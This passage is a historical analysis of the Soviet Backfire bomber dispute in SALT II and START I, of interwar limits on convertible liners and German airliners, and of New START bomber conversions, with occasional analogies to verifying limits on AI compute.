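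The Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs increasingly doubted the cap, so Ford made another offer in February. The main treaty would follow the Vladivostok terms, and a separate three-year package would cover the Backfire and cruise missiles, with a freeze on Backfire production. The Soviets angrily rejected it. Croker argues that they did so because they still preferred something closer to the January offer. If so, the cap of 275 may have been closer to acceptance than Dobrynin's guarantee implied.

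American officials kept drafting proposals to postpone the Backfire question. The Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* would have deleted the reference to the bomber and left it unlimited "for time being". Another proposal in the same library set October 1977 as the target for settling the "gray areas" in separate talks. With an election coming and Ronald Reagan challenging him from the right, Ford reluctantly concluded that he could not get an agreement in 1976.

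### Limits on use instead of a count

Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 intent on "wiping the slate clean" of Kissinger's packages, words quoted in the State Department's *Preface* to its SALT II documents. His agencies gave him three familiar choices. The State Department wanted the Vladivostok terms with the Backfire left out of the total, and the Pentagon wanted those terms plus a separate arrangement for the bomber. The third option left both the Backfire and cruise missiles out of the treaty. Senator Jackson sent a memo rejecting the State Department and Pentagon versions and saying the Backfire should count "pure and simple".

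Carter's more ambitious proposal of March 1977 called for deep cuts in Soviet heavy and multiple-warhead missiles and would have left the Backfire out of the count as long as the Soviets followed a list of measures to restrict its range. His Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, also took Moscow a fallback proposal that left the bomber and cruise missiles for later talks. The Soviets rejected both. In May, Vance offered to cover the Backfire and cruise missiles in a three-year protocol or executive agreement, and Gromyko refused that too.

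After the May meeting, the two ministers sent every open issue except the Backfire to their delegations in Geneva. Brezhnev had told two American administrations that it was not a heavy bomber, and he saw a demand for formal limits as a challenge to his word. So Vance discussed the bomber with Dobrynin and Gromyko outside the regular talks.

The Americans were now trying to write a test based on how the Backfire was deployed. In July 1977 Paul Warnke, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), told a House committee that the Soviets would have to keep the bomber away from Arctic bases and not station tankers with it. That November he and Vance assured senators that satellites and other sensors could detect Backfires being paired with tankers. In April 1978 Vance asked the Soviets for limits on training, a ban on forward basing, and a constant production rate. Gromyko rejected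 parts of the proposal.

Vance did not demand a ban on upgrades to the Backfire's range or payload because he wasn't sure that the United States could verify one. His government also wanted twelve assurances, which he reportedly found so ridiculous that he left his deputy, Leslie Gelb, to negotiate them.

The Soviets preferred to make a promise about the Backfire. At talks in Moscow in the summer of 1977, two Soviet officials suggested that Brezhnev's assurances ought to be enough. Warnke reported this to his colleagues, and the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* describes the suggestion as a significant retreat from Gromyko's position in May. In September Gromyko offered a letter giving the aircraft's specifications and some measures to keep it from intercontinental missions.

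### "Count or counter"

General David Jones, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1978, wanted to give Moscow a choice between counting the Backfire under the ceiling and facing a large and very expensive upgrade of American air defences. David Aaron, a White House official, suggested a cheaper response, an American equivalent of the Backfire that would also stay out of the total. Carter liked the idea, but Jones publicly rejected it at a press conference in July.

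The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Jones made his case to Carter on 2 September 1978. He was concerned about what would happen after SALT II. If later agreements cut the counted forces while the Backfire fleet grew, the uncounted bombers would make up a larger share of Soviet strength. Three hundred of them equal 12.5 percent of a 2,400 ceiling but 20 percent of a 1,500 ceiling, the lowest American officials had considered in 1972. The Soviets could also add refuelling after 1985 and have a ready-made intercontinental force, even if they had no such plan at the time. Jones didn't claim that the Backfire would matter in an all-out nuclear exchange, when both sides would have far more weapons than they needed.

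The Joint Chiefs based their argument on the Backfire's capability and conversion time. They accepted that its main missions were regional and naval, and that older Soviet bombers were the chief air threat to the United States. They still wanted the Backfire in the total because it could reach the United States, whatever the Soviets meant it for. Jones could not tell Carter whether the Joint Chiefs would support a treaty that left the aircraft out.

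Warnke replied that the Backfire was a matter of tactics and that there was "no chance of counting" it. He said that trying to count it would bring forward-based systems back into the talks, create verification problems and perhaps lead to restrictions on American forces. Carter thought other issues were more important militarily, but that the Backfire was almost as important politically as all the rest combined, because the public could easily understand that a regular bomber was missing from the count.

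They did agree on how to use the Backfire issue in the bargaining. Warnke would tell Moscow that Carter would try to resolve it only if the Soviets accepted the American package on everything else. Jones had argued for the same approach, wanting to keep the bomber as leverage to protect the number and range of American cruise missiles.

Later that month, Carter told Gromyko that the United States reserved the right to build a comparable aircraft. This made the two sides formally equal without setting a numerical limit, although the United States had no such aircraft in production and its top general didn't want one. In October, Vance found that the Soviets would not put in writing all the assurances he thought the Senate would need. They had agreed not to raise the Backfire's production rate but would not say what the rate was.

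In November, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, raised another loophole. The Soviets might arm Backfires with cruise missiles that they described as conventional, and the United States could have little confidence that the warheads were not nuclear. Carter had wanted to exempt American conventional cruise missiles from the planned ban, but he gave that up to close the loophole, so leaving the Backfire out of the total led to a new restriction on American weapons.

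Vance and Dobrynin met about 25 times between January and late May 1979, mostly to settle the last few issues. They worked out the content and form of the Soviet assurances, and the negotiators changed the joint draft treaty to match.

### Why the trade mattered more than the range

The agencies that opposed counting the Backfire made arguments that held even if the CIA's range estimate was wrong. Croker reports that the State Department accepted an "undisputed, though marginal" intercontinental capability. The department argued that the Soviets had designed the aircraft for medium-range missions, that it was no more effective than the more numerous American aircraft in Europe, and that the United States would lose far more than it gained if the talks reopened the question of forward-based systems. ACDA added that Soviet deployments had confirmed the bomber's regional role, though it still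 wanted some restraints. National Security Council staff saw no logic in counting an aircraft just because it was big and had some intercontinental range.

Moscow argued that both sides' weapons should be treated alike. According to an American record at the Ford Presidential Library, only four Politburo members understood SALT, but all of them understood the Backfire. They believed they had already agreed at Vladivostok to leave out 1,200 American units that could reach Soviet territory. If the ability to reach the other side's territory was the test for the Backfire, they thought all 1,200 should count too. Instead, as they saw it, Washington had added thousands of cruise missiles to its own side and made a demand that would take away hundreds of Soviet weapons.

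Suppose each side holds 2,400 agreed weapons and the Soviets also have 300 Backfires. Adding only the Backfires puts the Soviets ahead by 2,700 to 2,400. Adding every weapon that can reach the other side's homeland puts the United States ahead by 3,600 to 2,700, if the Soviet claim of 1,200 additional American weapons is right. Even a quarter of that number would cancel out the Backfires. These totals are the same whether the Backfire's range is 7,000 km or 10,000 km.

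In January 1976, Kissinger told the National Security Council that Schlesinger had been willing to let the Backfire "run free" if the Soviets promised never to raise forward-based systems again. Schlesinger was willing to do this even though he considered the Backfire a heavy bomber. Under Carter, the Pentagon's SALT staff would have counted the Backfire if Moscow had agreed to leave forward-based systems alone. The staff expected Moscow to refuse, because the United States had bases close to the Soviet Union and the Soviets had nothing similar near the United States.

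Cruise missiles affected the outcome in the same way. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, told his staff that they were far more important than the Backfire, and the Pentagon's civilian leadership moved from wanting the bomber counted to a neutral position. The intelligence agencies were still arguing about its range, so new evidence about the aircraft can hardly explain the shift. After Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, American bombers depended even more on air-launched cruise missiles. The American package at the September 1978 meeting set no limit on how many of these missiles the United States could have before 1985. Brzezinski remarked that the Soviets were taking the same sort of approach with the Backfire.

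The range dispute weakened Johnson's negotiating position in 1975, and the low estimates made it easier for Carter's officials to defend leaving the aircraft out. If every agency had agreed that the Backfire could bomb the United States and fly home, Washington would probably have demanded more in return. But the Soviets would still have had to scrap another weapon for each Backfire they counted, and would still have pointed to the American aircraft in Europe.

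## Whether a promise could replace a count

At Helsinki in 1975, Leonid Brezhnev told Gerald Ford that the Soviets could not use the Backfire against the United States, but the Americans wanted more than a spoken assurance. On 16 June 1979, two days before he and Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, Brezhnev handed Carter a four-sentence written statement about the bomber. That statement and the right to build a similar bomber were all that Washington got for leaving the Backfire out of the total.

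### The statement and the figure of 30

In the text, which Croker reprinted, the Soviet side called the Tu-22M a medium bomber and made three promises:

- It "does not intend to give this airplane the capability of operating at intercontinental distances".
- It will not increase the bomber's radius so as "to enable it to strike targets on the territory of the USA", and does not intend to give it that ability in any other way, including by refuelling in the air.
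- It will not increase the production rate "as compared to the present rate".

Brezhnev's wording was firmer on radius and production, where he promised what the Soviets "will not" do, than on refuelling, where he described only what they did not intend to do. A government can change its intentions without breaking its word, and refuelling was probably the quickest way to extend the bomber's reach.

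Brezhnev's statement was also geographically imprecise. It referred to American territory, which includes Alaska, while SALT II's range threshold for land-based missiles referred to the continental United States. Backfires had reportedly flown from Anadyr, about 800 km from Nome. Even the 2,200 km radius that Moscow claimed would have covered that trip, so on a literal reading the Soviets were promising not to give the aircraft an ability it already had. Both sides presumably had the lower 48 states in mind.

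The quarrel at Vienna was about the "present rate", for which the statement gave no figure. After Brezhnev read the text aloud, Carter asked him to confirm that the rate was 30 a year, and Andrei Gromyko refused to answer. The argument continued the next day, when Carter pounded the table and said that he had come in good faith, believing that the two sides had already settled the matter. Cyrus Vance and Gromyko also argued sharply. Brezhnev finally threw up his hands, stated for the record that the figure was 30, and called this "another Soviet concession".

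Carter formally replied that the United States was entering SALT II on the basis of these commitments and considered them "essential to the obligations assumed under the Treaty". He also told the Soviets that any significant increase in the Backfire's range or payload would be inconsistent with their statement. They answered that American interpretations did not bind them. The two sides therefore left Vienna without agreeing on a limit to upgrades, though they had agreed on a production number.

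### The objections in Congress

The treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Carter's officials had not expected the Backfire to become a rallying point, but opponents seized on it as an objection that voters could understand.

Many senators were lawyers, and they were most comfortable asking whether the promise was legally binding. According to Croker, the Foreign Relations Committee saw only an English text with Vance's signature and no Russian one. The published version notes that the Russian original was attached, though that would not have supplied a signature. The State Department advised that the statement was a valid and binding contract. Many senators doubted this, and Gromyko's behaviour at Vienna gave them reason to. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat who supported the treaty, considered the document unenforceable and of marginal value. He and Senator Exon of Nebraska proposed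 attaching a Russian text to the ratification papers so that the Soviets could acknowledge it publicly in a forum of their choice.

Other critics thought the legal question was beside the point because the promise was untrue. The Soviets had promised not to give the Backfire a range that American agencies agreed it already had, at least marginally. They had also promised not to extend its range by refuelling, though it already carried a refuelling probe. In a draft report, the majority of the Senate Armed Services Committee called the statement false and argued that making it binding would be worse than leaving it alone, since the public might then think the problem had been solved. Ten members had voted to issue the report. Seven others answered only "present", on the grounds that judging treaties was the Foreign Relations Committee's job.

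The charge that the Soviet promises were false is weak for a return flight but fair for a one-way mission. The second promise concerned the bomber's "radius of action", the distance it can fly out and still return, which every American estimate put below SALT's 5,500 km threshold. But the first promise ruled out operating at "intercontinental distances" without mentioning a return, and the CIA accepted that the bomber could fly that far one way.

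An Armed Services panel in the House, which has no vote on treaties, objected that the assurances would restrain the Backfire in peace but not in war. The panel called such limits "wholly irrelevant if not patently ridiculous", because in any attack on the United States the Soviets would use whatever weapons they had at the time.

That argument is strong against the promise on refuelling, because no assurance would have stopped Soviet commanders from pairing Backfires with tankers once a war had started. It is much weaker against the production limit, which would have restricted how many Backfires they had to fly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted the aircraft in the total, but they described the production limit as the most important constraint the United States had obtained.

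The Defense Department judged that the Soviets could upgrade the Backfire fairly quickly by adding fuel tanks outside the aircraft or in its weapons bay, while better engines or a longer fuselage would take more work. The House panel believed that American satellites could miss significant improvements. The Foreign Relations Committee thought that the United States would probably detect large-scale upgrades or a rise in production, but it could not rule out Soviet plans to hold the Backfire in reserve for a later strike.

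Levin also wondered whether the United States would have cause to abandon the treaty if the Soviets built 31 or 32 aircraft in a year. The State Department's position was that Washington had insisted on 30 and would abrogate the treaty if Moscow exceeded that number, whether or not the Soviets accepted this as grounds. The treaty limited about 2,500 Soviet missile launchers and bombers, and it is hard to believe that any president would have given up those limits over one more Backfire, as the Soviets could also work out.

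Levin leaned towards voting for the treaty anyway, partly because the assurances limited the Soviet bomber while leaving the United States free to build an equivalent. Sam Nunn of Georgia, whose vote both sides wanted, thought the Backfire was far from the most dangerous issue in SALT. The bomber was no use for a first strike, and in his view the Soviets would be foolish to waste such a good regional bomber on an intercontinental mission.

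The European allies complained instead that Brezhnev had promised only not to threaten the United States. A Backfire that fully complied with his statement could still be used against them. Croker quotes a remark from the time: "a bad Backfire kills Americans, a good Backfire kills Europeans".

### The committee's conditions and a fractional count

The Foreign Relations Committee, which issued its report on 19 November 1979, sorted its conditions by how far they involved the Soviets. Category I conditions needed no formal notice to the Soviets. The United States would formally communicate Category II conditions without asking for agreement, while Category III conditions required explicit Soviet agreement before the treaty could come into force.

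The committee adopted a Category III reservation requiring the Soviets to agree that Brezhnev's statements were legally binding. It also adopted a Category II understanding that a significant increase in the Backfire's range or payload would be inconsistent with those statements and would justify American withdrawal. Members voted against putting the understanding in Category III. Moscow would therefore have had to accept Brezhnev's vague statements as binding, but not the American interpretation that gave them most of their content. Given what the Soviets had said at Vienna, demanding that they accept both might well have ended the treaty.

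The committee rejected an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three-fourths of a delivery vehicle and each American FB-111 as one-half. These fractions are values of the weight *w* in the made-up case at the start. The amendment's effect would have depended on the forces each side had at the time. The two states declared 2,504 Soviet and 2,283 American launchers and heavy bombers when they signed. A later CIA study put the number of Backfires in July 1979 at 131, and the United States had 75 FB-111s.

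| | Declared total, June 1979 | Added by the amendment | New total | Cuts needed to reach 2,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 2,504 | 131 × 3/4 ≈ 98 | 2,602 | 352 instead of 254 |
| United States | 2,283 | 75 × 1/2 = 37.5 | 2,320.5 | 70.5 instead of 33 |

The Soviet count would also have grown each year, because thirty new Backfires at three-fourths each would have used up another 22.5 places, while the number of FB-111s was not growing. Croker calls the proposal a "killer amendment", one that the Soviets would have refused.

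The weights look like a political compromise. They counted an FB-111 as two-thirds of a Backfire, although it weighed less than half as much. Comparing payload or unrefuelled range would have given a different ratio, and the two states would first have had to agree on which measure to use. A fraction also would not have removed Moscow's main objection. Any weight above zero meant scrapping existing weapons, and if a medium bomber could count as three-fourths, the Soviets could reasonably ask what an American strike aircraft in West Germany should count as.

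The committee conceded that the Backfire had enough range to belong in the total. It left the bomber out because it expected the Soviets to refuse to count it, and because it did not want to trade the Backfire for limits on American aircraft in Europe. Privately, members recognised that it would be hard to vote against a floor amendment to count an aircraft that everyone agreed could bomb the United States.

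Soon after the committee reported, Carter asked the Senate's leaders to move the treaty to the bottom of the calendar. Croker, writing in 1980, attributed this to a lack of votes rather than to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The reservation and the understanding never took effect, and Brezhnev's promise kept the uncertain status it had at Vienna.

### What the Soviets built

Four years later, some American intelligence officials suspected that production had risen above 30 a year. To check, the National Photographic Interpretation Center reviewed its satellite images back to 1969. Its findings are in the CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983).

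The analysts used only images taken between 15 June and 15 July of each year, when they had the most and clearest images. They counted the Backfires at the Kazan factory, two flight-test centres and ten airfields. They calculated each year's production as the increase in the cumulative total since the previous July.

| July to July | Backfires built | C models among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–77 | 16 | 0 |
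| 1977–78 | 31 | 1 |
| 1978–79 | 22 | 4 |
| *Brezhnev's statement, June 1979* | | |
| 1979–80 | 30 | 5 |
| 1980–81 | 31 | 8 |
| 1981–82 | 31 | 8 |
| 1982–83 | 30 | 17 |

In the four years after the promise, the Soviets built 122 Backfires, or 30.5 a year, while the promise allowed 120. The analysts were highly confident that the Soviets had built at least 30 each year and did not believe that they had built more than 31 in any year, which implies a total between 120 and 124.

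Levin's thirty-first aircraft apparently appeared in two of the four years, but that excess was small compared with the problems of counting. The 1981–82 figure left out a fuselage of unknown model that had sat at the Ramenskoye test centre from October to December 1981. The Soviets had also built some airframes for structural tests, and some aircraft had probably crashed. One that left the factory in August and crashed the following May would never have appeared in a July picture. At least six Backfires at Kazan in the early summer of 1983 had no engines, and nobody at Vienna had defined whether such an aircraft had been "produced". The promise also did not specify when a year began.

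These errors especially affect checks on a rate limit, because the analyst has to subtract one count from another. If each July total can be wrong by two aircraft, the difference can be wrong by four, which is 13 percent of an allowance of 30.

According to the count, the factory built 22 Backfires in the year before Brezhnev's statement and averaged 23 a year over the previous three years. Read strictly, a promise not to exceed the "present rate" might have held the Soviets to fewer than the 30 a year that Carter fought to get on the record. The figure of 22 was probably misleading, since the analysts attributed that year's low output to retooling for a new model and the previous year's high output to a backlog from a parts shortage. Still, a number negotiated without agreed data was likely to favour the side that knew its own production.

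Whether the promise changed anything is less certain. The majority of the Senate Armed Services Committee had argued that the treaty let the Soviet programme continue much as it would have without it. The CIA's figures fit that view, but they also fit restraint, because output that had varied between 16 and 31 settled at 30 or 31 for four years. If the House panel was right that the Soviets had greatly expanded their production capacity by 1979, restraint is the better explanation.

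### Refuelling and upgrades

The limit on production did not stop the Soviets from improving the Backfire. In the last year of the CIA count, more than half of the new Backfires were the C model, which had reached a training base in March 1981 and the operational base at Poltava that June. If the Russian figures are right, the C had about a third more range than the B.

An increase of that size would seem to meet the Senate committee's test of a "significant" upgrade, but it is harder to call it a breach of what Brezhnev wrote. He had ruled out only an increase in radius that would let the bomber strike American territory. On the Russian figures, the C, unlike the B, could just have flown one way from Murmansk to New York, but its radius still fell far short. American intelligence had also seen a C at Ramenskoye in August 1977, almost two years before the summit, so the negotiators could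 have named the new model in the text. But Vance had not pressed for a ban on upgrades because he doubted it could be verified.

The Soviets went further than their stated intention on refuelling and eventually took the equipment off all their Backfires. This is less reassuring if the defector was right that every base kept screw-in probes. A missing probe is visible from outside, but refitting it adds little to the conversion time if a mechanic can do it before take-off.

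Long-range missiles could also have overcome the limit on the bomber's radius. The National Interest's *Will Russia's New Tu-22 Change the Dynamics of Nuclear War?* describes Soviet tests in the early 1980s of cruise missiles on the Tu-22M, with a range of around 3,000 km. A bomber with a radius of 3,500 km could in principle have released such a missile at the edge of its radius, hit a target 6,500 km from base, about the distance from Murmansk to New York, and flown home. The magazine is a thin source, and tests don't show that the missiles were deployed. But SALT II already covered this possibility by counting any type of bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range over 600 km as a heavy bomber. Fitting the missiles would have brought the Backfire into the total without anyone having to decide what Brezhnev had intended.

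### The declaration of 1991

The two governments had the same argument again in the talks that led to the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, known as START I. The Americans wanted the Backfire counted as a heavy bomber, and the Soviets wanted it left out altogether. They settled on another promise. When the treaty was signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, the Soviet foreign minister gave the US Secretary of State a "Declaration Concerning the Tu-22M Medium Bomber". The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* sets out its two obligations:

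- The Soviet Union would not give the Backfire an intercontinental capability in any manner, including by equipping it for refuelling in the air.
- It would have no more than 300 Backfires in its air force and 200 in its navy, and could not use spare places in one service for the other.

The declaration would last as long as the treaty. Both sides treated it as "politically binding" rather than "legally binding". According to the analysis, a state can enforce a legal commitment under international law, but a political one has no rules on compliance, modification or withdrawal. A state may therefore drop a political commitment without legal penalty, though the other side will respond politically if the state breaks it.

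The negotiators clearly chose to leave the Backfire declaration as a political commitment, because they could make a side promise binding when they wanted to. On 30 July 1991 the Soviet delegation gave a written assurance that it would cut its heavy missiles by at least 22 a year. The American reply, reprinted in the State Department's *START Treaty Associated Documents*, specified that the two letters together "shall constitute an agreement" and would stay in force with the treaty. The two sides exchanged no such letters about the Backfire. The senators of 1979 had wanted to give Brezhnev's statement legal force, but twelve years later Washington accepted an openly political commitment.

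In other respects the new promise was easier to check. The Soviets now undertook not to equip the aircraft for refuelling, whereas in 1979 they had only stated their intentions, and analysts can look for the equipment in satellite images. They also replaced the limit of 30 aircraft a year, under which the fleet could grow indefinitely, with a limit of 500 on its total size. Analysts can check that total with a single count, and an error of two aircraft matters much less against 500 than against 30. The separate figures for the air force and the navy also limited deployment, since Moscow could not move naval Backfires into an air force that already had its 300.

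The ceiling was generous, though. The CIA had counted 253 Backfires in July 1983, including those at the factory, at test centres and on display. At 30 more a year, the total would have reached 500 in the autumn of 1991. Tupolev built 497 before production ended in 1993, so the Soviets could have kept every Backfire and still been under that total.

The United States and the Soviet Union also each made a political declaration that day on nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines. Each side could deploy up to 880 with ranges over 600 km, more than the United States had or planned to have. Washington had refused to include these missiles in the treaty, partly because it thought nobody could verify a limit on them. Backfires and sea-launched cruise missiles both ended up outside the main total, as in Henry Kissinger's "hybrid" category of 1975, now with separate numerical limits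 that neither side could legally enforce.

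## Treaty rules for ships and aircraft that could be converted

The Backfire is only a partial guide to AI compute, because it was a military aircraft and the two governments disputed its range. Most AI chips belong to private companies, and manufacturers publish the chips' speed, but a rival cannot know what the owners will use them for next year. Merchant ships and airliners posed a similar problem between the world wars, because a state could arm them in wartime. Governments tried to restrict their performance and how owners prepared them for arming, and considered taking them out of national ownership. Nuclear treaties later had to deal with bombers that a state wanted to alter so that they would no longer count.

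### Guns on ocean liners

The Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922 set long-term limits on each country's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire had equal limits of 525,000 tons, while Japan could have 315,000 and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 15 to 9 to 5 (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

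Merchant ships did not count toward these totals. Article XIV barred the five powers from preparing them in peacetime for conversion into warships, except for "the necessary stiffening of decks" for guns of up to 6 inches in calibre. A gun that size puts a heavy load on the deck when it fires, and a shipyard can reinforce the deck more easily during construction than after a war has started.

The clause therefore restricted preparation but not the size or speed of merchant ships. It also limited how dangerous a converted ship could quickly become. The treaty allowed battleships 16-inch guns and smaller warships 8-inch guns, so a liner that used the exception in full would still have been a weak fighting ship. Britain had armed liners as cruisers in the First World War and did so again with about fifty ships in 1939, after the treaty had lapsed. One of them, the Rawalpindi, had eight 6-inch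 guns when the German battleship Scharnhorst, which had nine 11-inch guns, sank it that November.

The treaty provided no inspectors to enforce Article XIV. A foreign naval attaché could look at a liner in port, but deck reinforcement for a 6-inch gun presumably looked much like reinforcement for a larger one, and the planking could hide either.

The bigger gap was in Article XI, which exempted tenders, troop transports and other naval auxiliaries as long as they were "not specifically built as fighting ships". The exemption therefore depended on the purpose a ship was built for, and Article XIV's ban on preparations did not cover these ships because they were not merchant vessels. In the early 1930s, before the treaty expired at the end of 1936, the Japanese navy began building a submarine tender, the Taigei, and two fast oilers, all designed so that a shipyard could later turn them into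 aircraft carriers. All three became carriers between 1940 and 1942.

The Taigei also shows how unreliable an owner's estimate of conversion time can be. The navy expected the work to take three months from December 1941, but it took more than eleven, partly because an American bomb hit the ship in the dockyard.

In 1939 Japanese shipyards also laid down two liners, the Kashiwara Maru and the Izumo Maru, with a large naval subsidy and a design that allowed for conversion. Both entered service as carriers in 1942. Japan was no longer bound by the treaty by then, but Article XIV would have been hard to apply even if it had been. The article banned preparations for "warlike armaments", and it isn't obvious that a flight deck counts as one. A high top speed, strong decks and ample space between decks make a ship easier to convert, but a passenger line might want these features anyway.

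The 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which Japan did not sign, defined auxiliaries more tightly. They still had to be ships not built specifically for fighting, and now they also could not carry a gun above 6.1 inches, more than eight guns above 3 inches, or equipment for launching torpedoes. An observer had some chance of seeing these features, but a tender with none of them could still have been designed for later conversion.

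### Speed limits for German airliners

Germany's airliners faced much stricter rules. The Treaty of Versailles had denied the country a military air force, and the Allies also stopped it from building civil aircraft until May 1922. They then allowed civil production within technical limits, treating an aircraft as military if it could exceed 170 km/h at 2,000 metres, climb above 4,000 metres, or carry a useful load over 600 kg. A single-seater with an engine over 60 horsepower also counted as military, and another rule restricted fuel.

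This was a capability test with published numbers, so nobody had to decide what a designer had intended. Compliance was also much easier to check than under Article XIV, because an Allied committee in Germany could demand lists of factories, aircraft and pilots. Germany accepted these checks because it had lost a war. Two states negotiating as equals would have to agree to such checks on their own companies.

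The limits had a real effect inside Germany, but manufacturers moved some of their work abroad. Junkers built aircraft near Moscow and in Sweden, where it produced a bomber version of its three-engined G 24 airliner. Dornier built flying boats in Italy, and Rohrbach set up in Denmark. The Allies had limited what German companies could build in Germany, but the companies could still learn to build restricted aircraft abroad.

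The fixed limits also became outdated as airliners elsewhere got faster and larger. When Germany regained control of its airspace in 1923, it applied the same limits to foreign aircraft and impounded French airliners that exceeded them. This gave the Allies' airlines a reason to want the limits removed. An agreement in Paris in May 1926 removed the performance limits on civil aircraft but kept the ban on military ones.

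By the mid-1930s the new German air force was using the Junkers Ju 52, a successful airliner, as a stopgap bomber. The old limits would have prohibited that aircraft, but keeping them on paper probably wouldn't have stopped a government that was by then rearming in defiance of Versailles. The limits had held for four years because the Allies had inspectors in the country and were prepared to act on what they found. Some proposals for AI agreements would set comparable physical limits on clusters of chips, and those limits would also depend on access for inspectors.

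### Who should own the airliners?

At the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, several governments wanted to restrict or abolish bombers. That made civil aircraft more important. If two states each had 1,000 bombers and one also had 50 airliners it could convert, the airliners would be worth at most 5 percent of the other state's bomber force. If both states cut to 100 bombers, the airliners could be worth half of that force, and if both abolished bombers, the state with the airliners would have the only bombing force. General Jones made the same argument about the Backfire in 1978.

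France proposed transferring ownership of civil air transport to an international organisation under the League of Nations, which would run it. The League would also control the heaviest bombers. The British draft convention of March 1933 proposed abolishing all military aircraft, but only if the conference could find an effective way to supervise civil aviation.

Neither plan took effect. Germany, which had no legal air force but had a strong national airline, opposed international ownership. The United States did not want to hand over its large domestic network, which posed no threat to Europe. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the talks broke down the following year.

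International ownership of airliners would have avoided the need to judge each aircraft's design, but a state going to war could still have seized the aircraft on its own airfields. The plan would have worked best if the fleet was spread so evenly that no state could seize a decisive share, which an airline flying a regular timetable could not guarantee.

### Visible differences between variants

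SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), took a different approach to aircraft that shared a bomber's basic design. It counted every aircraft of a listed type unless the aircraft had functionally related observable differences, like those the Soviet Union promised to give its Myasishchev tankers. A sealed bomb bay would presumably have qualified, but not a painted stripe, since a striped plane could still drop bombs.

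The negotiators accepted a weaker standard for another distinction. Heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted under the 1,320 ceiling for multiple-warhead missiles as well as in the overall total. To keep an ordinary B-52 out of the 1,320 count, the United States only had to make it distinguishable from those carrying cruise missiles by "externally observable differences", which did not need to have any function. It fitted its missile-carrying B-52Gs with small curved fairings where the wings met the fuselage. The fairings made these aircraft identifiable in photographs, but an ordinary B-52G without them might still have been quite easy to convert.

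The standard was probably lower because an error would have affected only a sub-ceiling, since every B-52 already counted in the aggregate. A tanker with no visible difference from a bomber, by contrast, would have left the count completely.

Each state could check the rule by satellite, and the owner could take cooperative measures to make the differences easier to see. Both states also promised not to deliberately conceal them. A bomber newly converted to carry cruise missiles was counted once it left the plant, when the other side could first photograph it. The treaty exempted from the count up to 16 aircraft used to test long-range cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles, but most of these also needed visible differences.

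The negotiators exempted one aircraft, the Tupolev-142, from the test altogether. They allowed the Soviets to improve it for anti-submarine work and wrote into the text that the exemption would not set a precedent. If the two sides had applied the rule consistently, the Soviets would have had to show on each aircraft that it could not serve as a heavy bomber.

Because SALT II never entered into force, the Soviet deadline for altering the tankers never took effect. The rule also works only when the relevant difference is on the outside of the aircraft, and New START had to cover a bomber whose nuclear equipment was mostly inside.

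### How to take a B-52 out of the count

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. A bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry. The treaty gave its owner two ways to remove it from the count:

- Elimination meant cutting off a wing or the tail, or cutting the fuselage in two. The cut could not be at an assembly joint, and the pieces had to stay visible to satellites for 60 days.
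- Conversion meant making the aircraft unable to use nuclear weapons. The owner then had to keep it on the ground, open to inspection, for 30 days. Afterwards it could fly conventional missions.

The United States converted 41 B-52Hs between 2015 and early 2017. By January 2026, 30 of them were in the active fleet, 10 were in storage and one had crashed, according to *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026).

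Converting a B-52 to carry only conventional weapons took modest work. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes a 2018 Russian letter describing the changes. Technicians removed a code-enabling switch and its connection box, fitted a plate to block the switch, took out cable connectors and capped the loose wires. The Washington treaty had required far more to remove a battleship from the count. Within six months, its owner had to remove the guns, ammunition, gun-aiming equipment and radio, along with either the side armour and conning tower or the engines. Within eighteen months, the owner generally had to sink the ship, scrap it or convert it into a target.

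Russia complained that it could not confirm the conversions. In February 2018 its foreign ministry said the United States had met the treaty limits partly by removing from the count 41 B-52Hs and 56 launch tubes for Trident submarine missiles, according to the Russian news agency TASS. The United States had disabled four tubes on each of 14 submarines, apparently by removing the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting the covers shut. TASS reported the same objection with the March 2021 treaty data, in which the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the treaty limit. Including the 97 disputed bombers and tubes would have raised the total to 897, or 12 percent over the limit, and the bombers accounted for 5 of those percentage points.

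The two governments disagreed over what conversion had to achieve. The treaty required the owner to make a weapon "incapable" in a way that the other side could confirm. Washington argued that this did not mean permanently incapable, and that Russia could use its inspections to check that nobody had put the parts back. Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained to a Russian journal that Moscow could not verify that the changes were "irreversible", according to Interfax. The American case was stronger on the treaty's wording, but the right to confirm a conversion is of little use if the inspector sees a blank plate and has to trust that the wiring behind it is dead.

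Ryabkov also said the United States could put up to 2,000 warheads back on its converted weapons. That looks too high if he meant only the bombers and submarine tubes in dispute. A B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 41 of them could carry 820. The missiles in the 56 submarine tubes would have to carry the other 1,180, or about 21 each, but SALT II capped submarine missiles at 14 warheads each.

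Russia was partly responsible for New START's weak rules on conversion and elimination. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes these rules as "far less demanding" than those of the first START treaty, and Moscow had reportedly complained about the cost of the older procedures. Under New START, a state could devise its own conversion procedure. If the other side had questions, the state had to discuss and demonstrate the procedure but could keep using it in the meantime.

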